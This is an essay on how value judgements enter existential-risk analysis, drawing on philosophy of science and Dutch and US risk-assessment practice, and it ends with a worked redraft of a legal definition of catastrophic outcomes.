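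Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do science without making value judgements. He thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. These were that scientists choose which problems to study and that, being human, they have biases. Opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that good scientists keep their biases out of it.

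Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

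One of Rudner's examples is close to existential risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, the Manhattan Project scientists had to accept the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner asked how high a probability of safety they had required, and why not higher. A 99.9% chance of success would be excellent for a batch of belt buckles, but few people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world.

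In a 2000 article on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. For example, they have to decide whether an ambiguous slide of rat tissue shows a tumour and how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones.

Estimates of the risk to people from low doses of a chemical can depend heavily on how scientists extrapolate from rats given high doses. Suppose 10% of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and a million people each receive 1 unit. If the risk is proportional to the dose and people react as rats do, 0.1% of the people, or 1,000, will develop tumours, but if doses below 5 units are harmless, none will. When scientists can't tell from the evidence which model is right, anyone who must give a single figure has to choose one, and a scientist who worries more about missing cancers than about needless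 regulation has a reason to choose the proportional model.

### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

In the best-known reply, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

Suppose an analyst is studying whether a new technology will lead to a permanent world dictatorship. If she warns the public and the danger is not real, the false alarm costs F. If she stays silent and the danger is real, the miss costs M. With p as the probability that the danger is real, a warning has the lower expected cost when

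p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this rule to two officials who accept the analyst's 4% estimate but disagree about the costs. It sets the cost of a false alarm at 1.

| | Cost of a miss | Warn above | Expected cost of silence at 4% | Expected cost of a warning at 4% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 99 | 1% | 3.96 | 0.96 | Warn |
| Official B | 9 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.96 | Stay silent |

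An analyst who reports 4% gives both officials the number they need without taking a side. She takes a side if she calls the technology "an existential risk" as a warning, because at 4% a warning makes sense only to someone who thinks a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. She also takes a side if she declares that the technology is not an existential risk, as Pielke did about climate change, based on RAND's assessment.

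The threshold can become absurdly low. If a miss is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified whenever the probability of disaster exceeds about one in a billion, and almost any frightening story would meet that standard. Cremer and Kemp compare this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that, even multiplied by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth, it outweighs the loss of the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers could set a minimum level of plausibility and ignore dangers below it. This would keep the field from studying fictional dangers, but whoever sets the minimum has to decide how bad it would be to ignore a real one, which is the judgement Rudner described.

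Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 4%, and must have decided that her grounds for it were good enough. This reply proves less than he thought, because a person can be 4% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence, just as she can feel cold without accepting a hypothesis about how cold she feels.

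The reply is stronger when it is about advice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts critics' objections to Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. An adviser may privately think that the probability is between 2% and 8%, but her form may offer only "below 5%" and "5% or more". Neither box matches what she believes, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse. The RAND team made a similar choice when it described the chance that climate change threatens civilisation or human survival as "low, but not zero".

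A precise number can also mislead. Cremer and Kemp warn that the public takes numbers as a sign of scientific credibility, and they say it is unclear how anyone could check the accuracy of Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. This is a good reason to explain where a number came from, but a weaker reason to replace it with a word, because readers may disagree about what counts as "low".

### Hedged findings

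The philosopher Gregor Betz, whose argument John disputes, defends the value-free ideal without relying on precise probabilities. He argues that scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. An analyst who can't defend a probability of 4% might be able to defend a range or, failing that, to say that a danger is possible. Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which instructs its authors to state how uncertain their findings are.

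Rudner's argument seems to apply here too, since somebody must decide how much doubt is reasonable. Betz can answer that once a claim is weak enough, doubting it is like doubting that the external world exists. Nobody, including scientists, weighs the moral consequences of being wrong about that.

This answer works well for subjects with plenty of evidence, but it has a serious drawback for existential risk. In 2023, the middle 90% of AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%. A finding that covered that whole range would be hard to dispute, but it would include both Official A's and Official B's thresholds, so someone would have to narrow it before either could act.

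John similarly objects that the climate panel has not avoided the need to "translate" claims. An analyst who turns a cautious technical finding into something a minister can use has to decide which qualifications to keep. If the minister's staff do this instead, the scientists may have kept to the value-free ideal, but somebody's values have still influenced the statement the minister receives.

### Mixed claims

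Scientists could settle every question about evidence and still need a value judgement to know what a finding means. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls an empirical claim "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. This claim depends on a value judgement about what well-being is.

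"Advanced AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely" is a mixed claim if "existential catastrophe" means the loss of humanity's potential for desirable development, but not if it means the death of every human being.

A traditional remedy is the philosopher Ernest Nagel's distinction between approving of a standard and judging how far something meets it. A researcher who follows him would write "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it", and could investigate this claim without believing that life satisfaction is what makes a life good.

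Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which account of well-being goes after the "if". There are too many to study them all, and some define well-being as knowledge of God. Value questions also recur during the research. Someone who defines well-being as authentic happiness, for instance, must decide which happiness is authentic. Leaving all such questions to philosophers would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, think attachment is crucial to children partly because they know what institutions do to orphans.

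Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the conditional wording. He argues that a scientist may choose a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet, and that philosophers who do their job properly will take into account what scientists know. He adds that defining terms could count as work that comes before science, but admits that deciding where science begins is partly a value judgement.

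Alexandrova identifies two dangers in mixed claims: "imposition", which is building in values that the people under study have good reason to reject, and "inattention", which is failing to notice the values. Peters thinks conditional wording guards against both, because the scientist states the definition openly and never says it is the best one.

He is right about many cases in existential risk. The three hypothetical analysts who reported 1%, 3% and 4% for the coming century could all have signed the same conditional report, with a risk of 1% if only extinction counts and 3% if a permanent dictatorship counts as well. But conditional reporting fails if the condition is itself evaluative. If an analyst reports that the risk is 3% "if existential catastrophe means the loss of desirable development", readers don't learn which futures the analyst included. Readers can also drop the condition,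 as journalists did when they reported Ord's estimate as the chance of extinction.

Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science under three rules:

1. Researchers should state the value judgements behind their measures.
2. They should check whether a finding holds on every account of value that people in the debate accept.
3. If it does not, they should consult the people concerned.

The check in the second rule can make an argument about values unnecessary. A permanent dictatorship would probably count as a catastrophe on most accounts of what is good, but the comfortable low-technology society would not. Alexandrova cites a similar case from well-being research. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not how they feel from day to day, so whether economic growth promotes well-being depends on the measure.

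Her model for consultation is the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. She proposes going further by holding meetings where scholars, the researchers doing the measurement, policymakers and a representative sample of the people affected discuss the options. She concedes that these meetings would be expensive and might not work.

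Existential risk makes consultation harder. The statisticians dealt with disagreement by including as many indicators as was practical. But a single probability of existential catastrophe must either include the low-technology society or leave it out. The people affected also include future generations, who can't be consulted.

### Assessment and management

In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that agencies regulating toxic chemicals keep a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but it did not recommend giving the two tasks to separate organisations. Its committee recognised that assessors must make choices that science can't settle, such as how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and wanted agencies to adopt guidelines for making those choices consistently.

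The Council's 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, recommended involving the public much earlier. Officials and affected people would help define the problem, including which harms to study, and analysis and discussion would inform each other throughout. Coal miners could then argue for counting deaths per worker before statisticians had settled on deaths per ton. Toxicologists would still estimate how a dose affects the body, without putting the answer to a vote.

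The 1996 approach suits existential risk better because the choice of harms affects the result so much. RAND's researchers decided to consider three kinds of harm besides deaths. That was reasonable, but on the 1996 view researchers should not make such decisions alone.

Risk assessment also depends on risk management for reasons unrelated to ethics. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. If a war or an eruption then put the equipment out of action for a long time, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive very quickly. Analysts therefore cannot estimate the danger from a war without knowing whether a government has chosen to spray. They can, however, give a separate estimate for each policy without judging which policy is best.

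### Dividing the field into four

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the subject matter into four areas of study, and they regard the last two in the table as better suited to scientific analysis.

| Area | What researchers would study |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad human extinction would be |
| Existential ethics | How good or bad different forms of society would be, now and in the far future |
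| Catastrophic risks | What causes global catastrophes, and how likely they are |
| Extinction risks | What contributes to human extinction, and how likely it is |

They accept that risk analysis will always be "at least partly subjective and value-laden", and claim only that precise definitions, openly stated assumptions and separating the areas "where possible" can make it more objective. They also expect the areas to overlap. For example, judging whether a measure against extinction is proportionate requires discussing what kind of society it would create.

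Risk analysis can be separated well from value judgements when the risk is extinction. A volcanologist can estimate how much ash an eruption would produce without deciding whether humanity ought to survive, and a philosopher can discuss whether extinction would be bad without knowing how likely it is.

The division into four areas works badly for the permanent dictatorship. Existential ethics would cover how bad the regime was, but no area clearly covers how likely it is. A dictatorship isn't extinction, and it isn't a global catastrophe if that means the death of a tenth of humanity. Its probability is as much a factual matter as the probability of an eruption, though the evidence is far worse. A fifth area, for the causes and likelihood of permanent political change, would fill the gap.

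The boundary between catastrophic and extinction risks is also awkward for Cremer and Kemp, who elsewhere object to sharp distinctions between ordinary global catastrophes and existential ones. They argue that nobody understands society well enough to know which disasters would change humanity's long-term course. They can reply that their extinction researchers would study smaller catastrophes as contributors to extinction. They also call the question "is this an existential risk?" naive, and would ask instead how much a process such as climate change raises the likelihood of extinction. This fits Jeffrey's proposal, since the answer is a change in probability rather than a yes or no.

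### What descriptive definitions leave out

Greaves has two doubts about removing evaluative language from the definition of existential catastrophe. One is that doing so often narrows the subject. Extinction definitions are the only purely descriptive ones she finds in use, and she thinks they miss too many of the cases that worry researchers.

She accepts some narrowing, such as requiring permanence, which rules out her imaginary sadist. Each added condition makes a definition more informative but less simple and less widely applicable.

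She also doubts whether descriptive wording helps people who disagree about values, since they can still argue about how bad the events are. It does help the analyst, because disagreement about how bad extinction would be does not change its estimated probability.

Greaves also suggests a compromise that avoids most of the difficulty. Researchers could use an evaluative concept of existential catastrophe to decide what to study, then carry out separate, "less evaluatively loaded" analyses of the events most likely to qualify, such as the use of AI to lock in a particular state of society. This approach would cover the permanent dictatorship, which Cremer and Kemp's four areas leave out. An analyst could estimate the chance that one government will control the whole world for at least a thousand years, and people with very different values could check the estimate.

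### Which separations survive

Analysts can most securely separate estimating the probability of a described event from judging how bad it would be. They can also separate reporting a probability from issuing a warning, as the two officials show. They have much more difficulty keeping values out of the choice of events to study, and Greaves's compromise is not meant to do so. They also cannot always keep values out of the estimate itself, because they have to choose between models when the evidence does not settle which is better.

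How much this last problem matters depends on the decision. Suppose several defensible models put the probability of a permanent dictatorship between 2% and 6%. An analyst advising Official A and Official B does not have to choose between the models, since the whole range lies between their thresholds of 1% and 10%. But for an official who thinks a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 4%, and the choice of model determines whether a warning is due. If the analyst reports only her preferred figure, she decides for the official whether to issue a warning.

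## How to draft a definition that keeps analysis and value judgements apart

Analysts can leave value judgements to officials only if their instructions allow it. Suppose a legislature tells an agency to assess "a risk of permanent loss of human flourishing". The analysts can't begin until somebody decides what flourishing is, how long a loss must last to count as permanent, and who is human. If the law doesn't assign those decisions to anyone else, the analysts will have to make them. Drafters can prevent this in several ways, and governments and researchers have already tried most of them.

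### Naming the outcomes

The simplest change is to replace "existential risk" with terms for specific outcomes, as Arnscheidt and colleagues do with "extinction risk" and "collapse risk". Those two terms don't cover a permanent dictatorship, so a drafter also needs a term for lock-in, a state of society that people are very unlikely ever to undo.

Analysts can then estimate each outcome without deciding whether a dictatorship is bad enough to share a name with extinction. Because the law lists outcomes rather than causes, it still applies when new dangers appear. But a list can't include a catastrophe that nobody has imagined yet, which a potential-based definition can cover, so the law should also have analysts describe anything important that the list omits.

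Readers can add the separate estimates together only if the two outcomes never both happen. If the chance of lock-in this century is 2% and the chance of extinction is 1%, the chance of at least one would then be 3%. If lock-in came first in half of the cases where extinction occurs, the total would be 2.5%.

Some of the new names also need more precise definitions. A drafter can avoid the dispute over Ord's account of collapse by defining collapse by observable signs, such as a large fall in population and the loss of electricity. "Lock-in" is too broad, because the permanent abolition of slavery would qualify. Limiting it to political power involves a value judgement about which kinds of permanence matter, but that judgement is then in the text of the law, where legislators can vote on it.

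### Moving values to the purpose clause

A drafter can keep the word "flourishing" in the law by putting it in the purpose clause, where the legislature gives its reasons for acting. The operative clauses, which set out what officials must do, then refer only to things that analysts can observe.

Dutch risk analysts use a similar arrangement, though not in a statute. ANV's *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023), the work of a network of research institutes and intelligence services, starts from six national interests, such as "physical safety" and "social and political stability". It divides them into 18 criteria that analysts can score. The criteria for physical safety, for example, are the number of deaths, the number of people with serious injuries or chronic illness, and shortages of basic needs.

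Pruyt's (2008) early guide to the Dutch method shows how far a definition can differ from what analysts measure. The guide defines social and political stability partly as a climate in which groups of people can live together well. To score the disruption of daily life, analysts counted the people who could not attend school, go to work, use public amenities, travel or shop, and noted how long this lasted. A scenario normally received the top score if this happened to more than a million people for a month.

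A measure of this kind can fail to serve its purpose. A national lockdown would get the top score for disruption even if it stopped a pandemic and most people supported it, and the lives it saved would count only under another criterion.

Value judgements can also re-enter the analysis through the choice of indicators. In Pruyt's guide, one of the six signs of harm to democracy was damage to accepted Dutch values and norms. The guide associated Dutch democracy with Western and Christian, Jewish and humanist values, and listed a disturbance of the population's make-up among the possible threats. One analyst could have scored immigration as harm to democracy on that basis, while another could have found the idea offensive.

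ANV's 2022 list no longer includes that indicator. Its five elements are the working of political representation, public administration, public order, an independent judiciary, and legal rights and freedoms. These still reflect a view of what democracy requires, but two analysts who disagree about immigration could use them and reach the same score.

Courts often consult a statute's purpose clause when an operative clause is unclear, so a judge could use the word "flourishing" to widen the list of outcomes. A drafter can reduce this risk by defining the outcomes precisely and stating that the purpose clause does not add to the list.

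### Reporting a profile of outcomes

An outcome profile describes what each event on a list of outcomes would do to people's lives, freedoms and institutions. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a detailed scale of this kind for the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, with five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. The table shows shortened versions of the top three levels for three of these harms.

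| Harm | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1–99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity |
| Human and civil rights | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting up to millions | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe for them |
| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

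A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would reach the top level for harm to rights and democracy but might rank low for physical harm, so a profile can record harm that a death count leaves out.

MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Its published probabilities refer to that overall level, so readers can't see which harm produced it. A bloodless dictatorship and an asteroid that killed everyone would both be "catastrophic", as would a disease that killed 1.1 million people. A drafter who wants readers to see these differences should require the agency to publish the level for every kind of harm, not just the maximum.

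The shared label "severe" also implies that the loss of up to a million lives is about as bad as the near-total suppression of rights for a similar number of people, since it covers both. A law can avoid this by giving each kind of harm its own units. It also needs levels with no gaps between them. On the MIT scale, severe financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

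Profiles have a long history in risk analysis. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) has an annex of examples, and RAND's assessment for the US government reported deaths separately from three other kinds of harm. A later Dutch guide, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, keeps even likelihood and impact separate, on the grounds that a single figure for risk draws attention away from both.

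However, a profile does not rank anything. An official with one budget who receives profiles of a pandemic and a coup still has to choose between them. If she does so privately, the public may never learn how she weighed deaths against freedom.

### Publishing results under several sets of values

The Dutch method also makes that weighing visible. In Pruyt's guide, analysts scored each scenario on ten criteria and then combined the scores under five value profiles. Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010) call this "pluralistic weighting".

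Four of the profiles were sketches of outlooks in Dutch society. Individualists trust the free market and technology, egalitarians care most about solidarity and nature, fatalists want to keep what they have, and hierarchists value tradition and community. The fifth profile gave every criterion the same weight. The table shows four of the ten weights.

| Value profile | Deaths | Economic costs | Nature | Democracy |
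|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 14% | 19% | 2% | 8% |
| Egalitarian | 12% | 4% | 13% | 13% |
| Fatalist | 13% | 10% | 4% | 11% |
| Hierarchist | 13% | 4% | 13% | 10% |
| Equal weights | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose a coup receives the top score for harm to democracy, a financial crash receives the top score for costs, and both score zero on everything else. The crash has the higher overall score on the individualist profile (19 against 8), but the coup has the higher score on the egalitarian one (13 against 4). With equal weights they tie. An official who saw only one ranking would not know that it depended on values. By contrast, the weight on deaths varies only between 10% and 14%.

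Somebody still has to write the profiles, and Pruyt acknowledges that he and his colleagues derived them intuitively rather than by a rigorous scientific method. Willis, Potoglou and colleagues (2012), in *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, examined whether the profiles were valid and how the government could develop weights that represented the Dutch population. According to *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, research could not confirm that the profiles reflected the diversity of Dutch values. Analysts following that guide calculate the main result with equal weights and use the other four profiles to test how much that result depends on the weights.

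Even equal weights, which look neutral, depend on how the analyst divides up the subject. The ten criteria covered five national interests, with three criteria for physical safety and one for the economy. If every criterion has equal weight, deaths and economic costs each count for 10%. If every interest has equal weight, economic costs count for 20% and deaths, as one of the three safety criteria, count for 6.7%. The guide tells analysts to try both weightings.

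Converting letter grades into numbers involves another judgement. In the guide's standard conversion, each grade counts three times as much as the one below, but the number of deaths in ANV's grades rises tenfold at each step. A disaster that kills 20 people would therefore get 3 points and one that kills 2,000 would get 27, so a hundred times as many deaths would count only nine times as much. Someone who thinks every death matters equally would want each grade to count ten times as much as the one below, a conversion the guide also offers as a test.

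The top grade for deaths in the Dutch national assessment starts at 10,000 and has no upper limit, so human extinction would score no higher for deaths than a very bad flood. This scale is adequate for a national assessment of floods and power cuts, but not for a law about existential risk.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the years of healthy life that people lose to illness and early death, is a second precedent. Its early editions discounted future years by 3% a year and gave extra weight to years lived as a young adult. Critics objected to both adjustments, and the researchers reported how the results changed without them. The 2010 edition dropped both.

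Discounting on its own can make a large difference. If a death costs someone L years of life and the discount rate is r, the discounted loss is

(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

At a 3% discount rate, a baby who would have lived another 80 years loses about 30 discounted years, and an older person who would have lived another 20 loses about 15. The baby's death counts four times as much as the older person's without discounting but only twice as much with it. A health minister who sees both results can tell whether the case for spending more on newborns depends on the discount rate.

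Averaging the profiles into a single figure can let one moral theory dominate the result. Cremer and Kemp point out that when moral theories are weighted by how much confidence we have in them, total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the rest once the calculation assumes a large future population. For example, if an analyst gives 99% of the weight to a theory that counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, and 1% to one that also counts 10¹⁶ future people, the second theory contributes about 12,000 times as much as the first to an estimate of how bad extinction would be. Publishing the two results side by side avoids this, though readers then have to accept that there may be no single answer.

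### Letting an accountable body set the threshold

Even with a full set of results, someone must decide how much risk is too much. Official A would act on a 1% chance of dictatorship, and Official B only on a 10% chance. Governments have faced a similar question about climate change, and they did not leave the decision to scientists.

The UN climate convention of 1992 commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not specify a level of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not choose one for them. In its 2001 report it grouped the evidence under five "reasons for concern":

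- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm between places and people
- total damage worldwide
- large and abrupt changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet

The scientists showed how each risk grows as the temperature rises. A reader who cares most about small islands and one who cares most about the world economy can look at different parts of the same chart. Governments then chose the limit, adopting 2°C in 2010. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they promised to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

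This separation was never complete, since scientists chose the five headings and judged where on the chart a risk became high. Governments also took eighteen years to set a number for "dangerous", and emissions kept rising in the meantime. A drafter can set a deadline for the decision and a provisional threshold that applies until then.

The Dutch government divides the work in a similar way. Experts score the scenarios, and a group of officials uses the results to propose which capabilities the country should strengthen. The proposal goes to the cabinet and parliament. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* openly lists "political motives" among the things that may influence priorities at that stage. Political motives are easier to defend there than in the scoring.

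For existential risk, it is harder to say which body is accountable. A national parliament answers to its own voters, but a pandemic or a world dictatorship would affect everyone, including people not yet born. A government might also have an interest in where the threshold is set. For example, one that hoped to stay in power forever would prefer a high threshold for lock-in. The law should therefore require the agency to publish its estimates whether or not they pass the government's threshold.

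Public deliberation can help with choices that neither experts nor ministers should make alone. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to use deliberation as well as surveys to learn what people hope for from the far future. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could discuss which outcomes to list and which value profiles to publish. The panel would cost money, and members from one country could not represent the world, but they would differ more from the people already in the field than another committee of specialists would.

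A review clause lets later legislators correct the definition. Under the Paris Agreement, governments assess their collective progress every five years, while the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires a new report only every ten. But frequent changes make results harder to compare. If the threshold for a global catastrophe fell from 10% of humanity to 5%, the estimated risk would rise even if the world were no more dangerous. After a change, the agency should therefore report at least one set of results under both the old and new definitions.

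### Marking which risks depend on contested values

Cremer and Kemp recommend clearly separating risks that threaten humanity on a wide range of values from risks that count only under a particular view of humanity's potential. An agency could list the two kinds separately. Permanent tyranny would probably go in the first list, and a comfortable low-technology society in the second. Officials could then start with the dangers most people agree on, and the report would still include the transhumanists' concern.

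To apply the rule, the agency needs a set of value profiles and a required level of agreement. Suppose it has ten profiles and puts an outcome in the first list if the outcome is a catastrophe under at least 90% of them. An outcome that is a catastrophe under eight profiles goes in the second list. If someone adds ten small variations on those eight profiles, the outcome is a catastrophe under 18 of 20 and moves to the first list, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever compiles the profiles can therefore influence the result.

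The agency must also decide whether to count moral theories or people. Human extinction is bad according to most moral theories, but at most 70% of the people in Coleman and colleagues' samples called it bad. If "nearly all values" meant 90% of the public, extinction itself would go in the second list. A sensible drafter would probably use a lower threshold or count theories instead, but either choice gives some people's views less influence.

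### Using ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government can also justify spending on catastrophic risks without deciding which of them are existential. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on these risks. They think strong longtermism is too demanding for a democracy, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They also think voters would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

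A rough calculation shows why. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million when they assess rules on road safety or pollution. In a country of about 340 million people, a programme that reduced the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. A $100 billion programme would be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance by only 0.003 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the value of future generations, people in other countries and humanity's potential.

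It does need an estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk, and that estimate may be little better than a guess. It also relies on values that economists have to choose. The 2025 study, for example, calculates the benefit of halving all human-caused catastrophic risks over the next hundred years. Its main version values a year of life equally no matter who lives it or when, and gives no weight to any species that might succeed humanity. Someone who would accept sentient machines as our successors would reject the second assumption.

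The first assumption matters even more. With a constant population and a discount rate of 3%, the whole future is worth about 33 times as much as one year, however long humanity lasts, whereas with no discounting a million years are worth a million times as much as one. The study's main version is therefore much closer to longtermism than to the analysis governments ordinarily use. To its credit, the study sets out these assumptions as numbered "postulates" and repeats the calculation with other discount rates, including negative rates, which value future people more than present people.

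Cost-benefit analysis works best for deaths because governments already have a standard value for preventing them, but they have none for political freedom. Economists could ask people how much they would pay to avoid a permanent dictatorship, but few people have thought about the question and rich respondents could offer more than poor ones. If the agency left freedom out, the only apparent cost of a dictatorship that killed nobody might be its effect on economic output. A law that relied only on this method would therefore repeat the main omission of an extinction-only definition.

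### Redrafting the flourishing clause

A drafter can combine these methods to fix the phrase "a risk of permanent loss of human flourishing", each part of which needs a different treatment.

| Original words | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "a risk of" | Sets no period and no minimum probability | The probability that an outcome begins before 2100, given as a range |
| "permanent" | Nobody can observe it | Separate estimates for 50, 200 and 1,000 years |
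| "loss" | Has no baseline | A stated change from the population at the start, or from expected deaths |
| "human" | May or may not include our successors | Living members of *Homo sapiens*, with successors on a separate list |
| "flourishing" | Requires a theory of what is good | A list of outcomes, with "flourish" only in the purpose clause |

A redraft might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature could change any of them.

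1. The purpose of this Act is to protect the ability of present and future people to flourish. This section does not extend the outcomes in section 2.
2. The agency shall estimate the probability that each of these outcomes begins before 2100:
   - extinction: no human beings are alive, or too few to maintain a population
   - mass death: excess deaths within ten years reach 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the world's population at the start
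   - collapse: the world's population falls by at least half, and fewer than a tenth of the survivors have electricity
   - political lock-in: at least 90% of the world's people live under governments that they cannot replace by election and that no independent court can restrain
3. For collapse and political lock-in, the agency shall estimate the probability that the condition begins before 2100 and then lasts at least 50, 200 and 1,000 years.
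4. The agency shall publish a range for each estimate, explain the models behind it, and describe the effects on deaths, rights and institutions separately. It shall not combine the outcomes into one figure unless it shows the result under every value profile that the legislature has approved.
5. The agency shall report separately on outcomes that are catastrophic only on some values, including permanent technological stagnation and the replacement of humans by other intelligent beings.
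6. The legislature shall decide what probability of each outcome requires action. It shall review this Act every five years, after consulting a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

### Testing the redraft on two cases

Under the original clause, analysts assessing a permanent dictatorship would have to choose an account of flourishing before they could say whether its subjects were still flourishing. With the redraft, they only need to forecast how many people will live under such governments and for how long.

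Suppose they think there is a 4% chance that the condition will begin before 2100. If it begins, they see a 50% chance that it will last 200 years and a 20% chance that it will last 1,000. They report

4% × 50% = 2% for at least 200 years

4% × 20% = 0.8% for at least 1,000 years

The small number of deaths doesn't affect whether the scenario qualifies, because the definition lists lock-in separately. It also makes no difference whether one dictator rules the world or three rivals divide it between them. A definition that referred to a single world government would have missed the second case.

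The redraft would still exclude a permanent tyranny over 85% of humanity, since the threshold is 90%. It would also count a regime that made its subjects happy, because the drafter chose to measure political power rather than contentment. A hedonist might object to that, but could identify the clause that causes the problem and propose an amendment.

A pandemic that kills 9% of humanity would cause about 740 million deaths. Under a strict 10% rule it would not be a global catastrophe, though another 82 million deaths would make it one. The redraft avoids relying on a single cutoff by requiring estimates at several thresholds. The pandemic passes the 1% and 5% thresholds but not the 10% one.

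Several thresholds also help when analysts can't predict the death toll exactly. Suppose they estimate a 5% chance of a pandemic that could kill anywhere from 6% to 14% of people. If it happened, there would be a 40% chance of it killing more than 10%. With thresholds at 5% and 10% of people killed, they would report a 5% chance of passing the lower threshold and a 2% chance of passing the higher one. If the law set only the higher threshold, they would report only the 2% chance and leave out more than half of the risk.

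But this pandemic shows that the redraft changes what the definition covers. If humanity recovered, most readers would say that it had not permanently lost its ability to flourish, so the old clause would probably have excluded the pandemic. The redraft includes it because mass death is on the list. A legislature that wanted to cover only lasting harm would need to delete that item, and the pandemic would then matter only insofar as it made collapse, lock-in or extinction more likely. A drafter who presented the longer list as a technical clarification would be changing the policy without saying so.

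### Who makes the remaining judgements

The redraft moves most value judgements out of the agency, but it doesn't eliminate them.

| Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes belong on the main list | The legislature, after consulting the citizens' panel |
| How many deaths and how many years to ask about | The legislature, at each review |
| Which value profiles the agency may use to combine results | The legislature |
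| What probability requires action | The legislature |
| How to divide money between the dangers | Ministers and the legislature, through the budget |
| Whether an election is real or a court independent | The agency's analysts |
| Which models to use when the evidence is unclear | The agency's analysts |

The two judgements left to the analysts are the hardest to take away from them. When a government holds elections but never loses them, experts can disagree about whether voters could really remove it. The law could name a published index of democracy and a cut-off score, which would make the results easier to reproduce, but the people who compile the index would then make the judgement.

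A legislature can't choose the models in advance, because it can't know which ones scientists will develop. But it can require the agency to publish the results of every model its reviewers consider defensible. If the legislature's threshold falls within the range of those results, the agency must report that the evidence does not settle whether the law requires action. Ministers then have to decide, and voters can hold them responsible.
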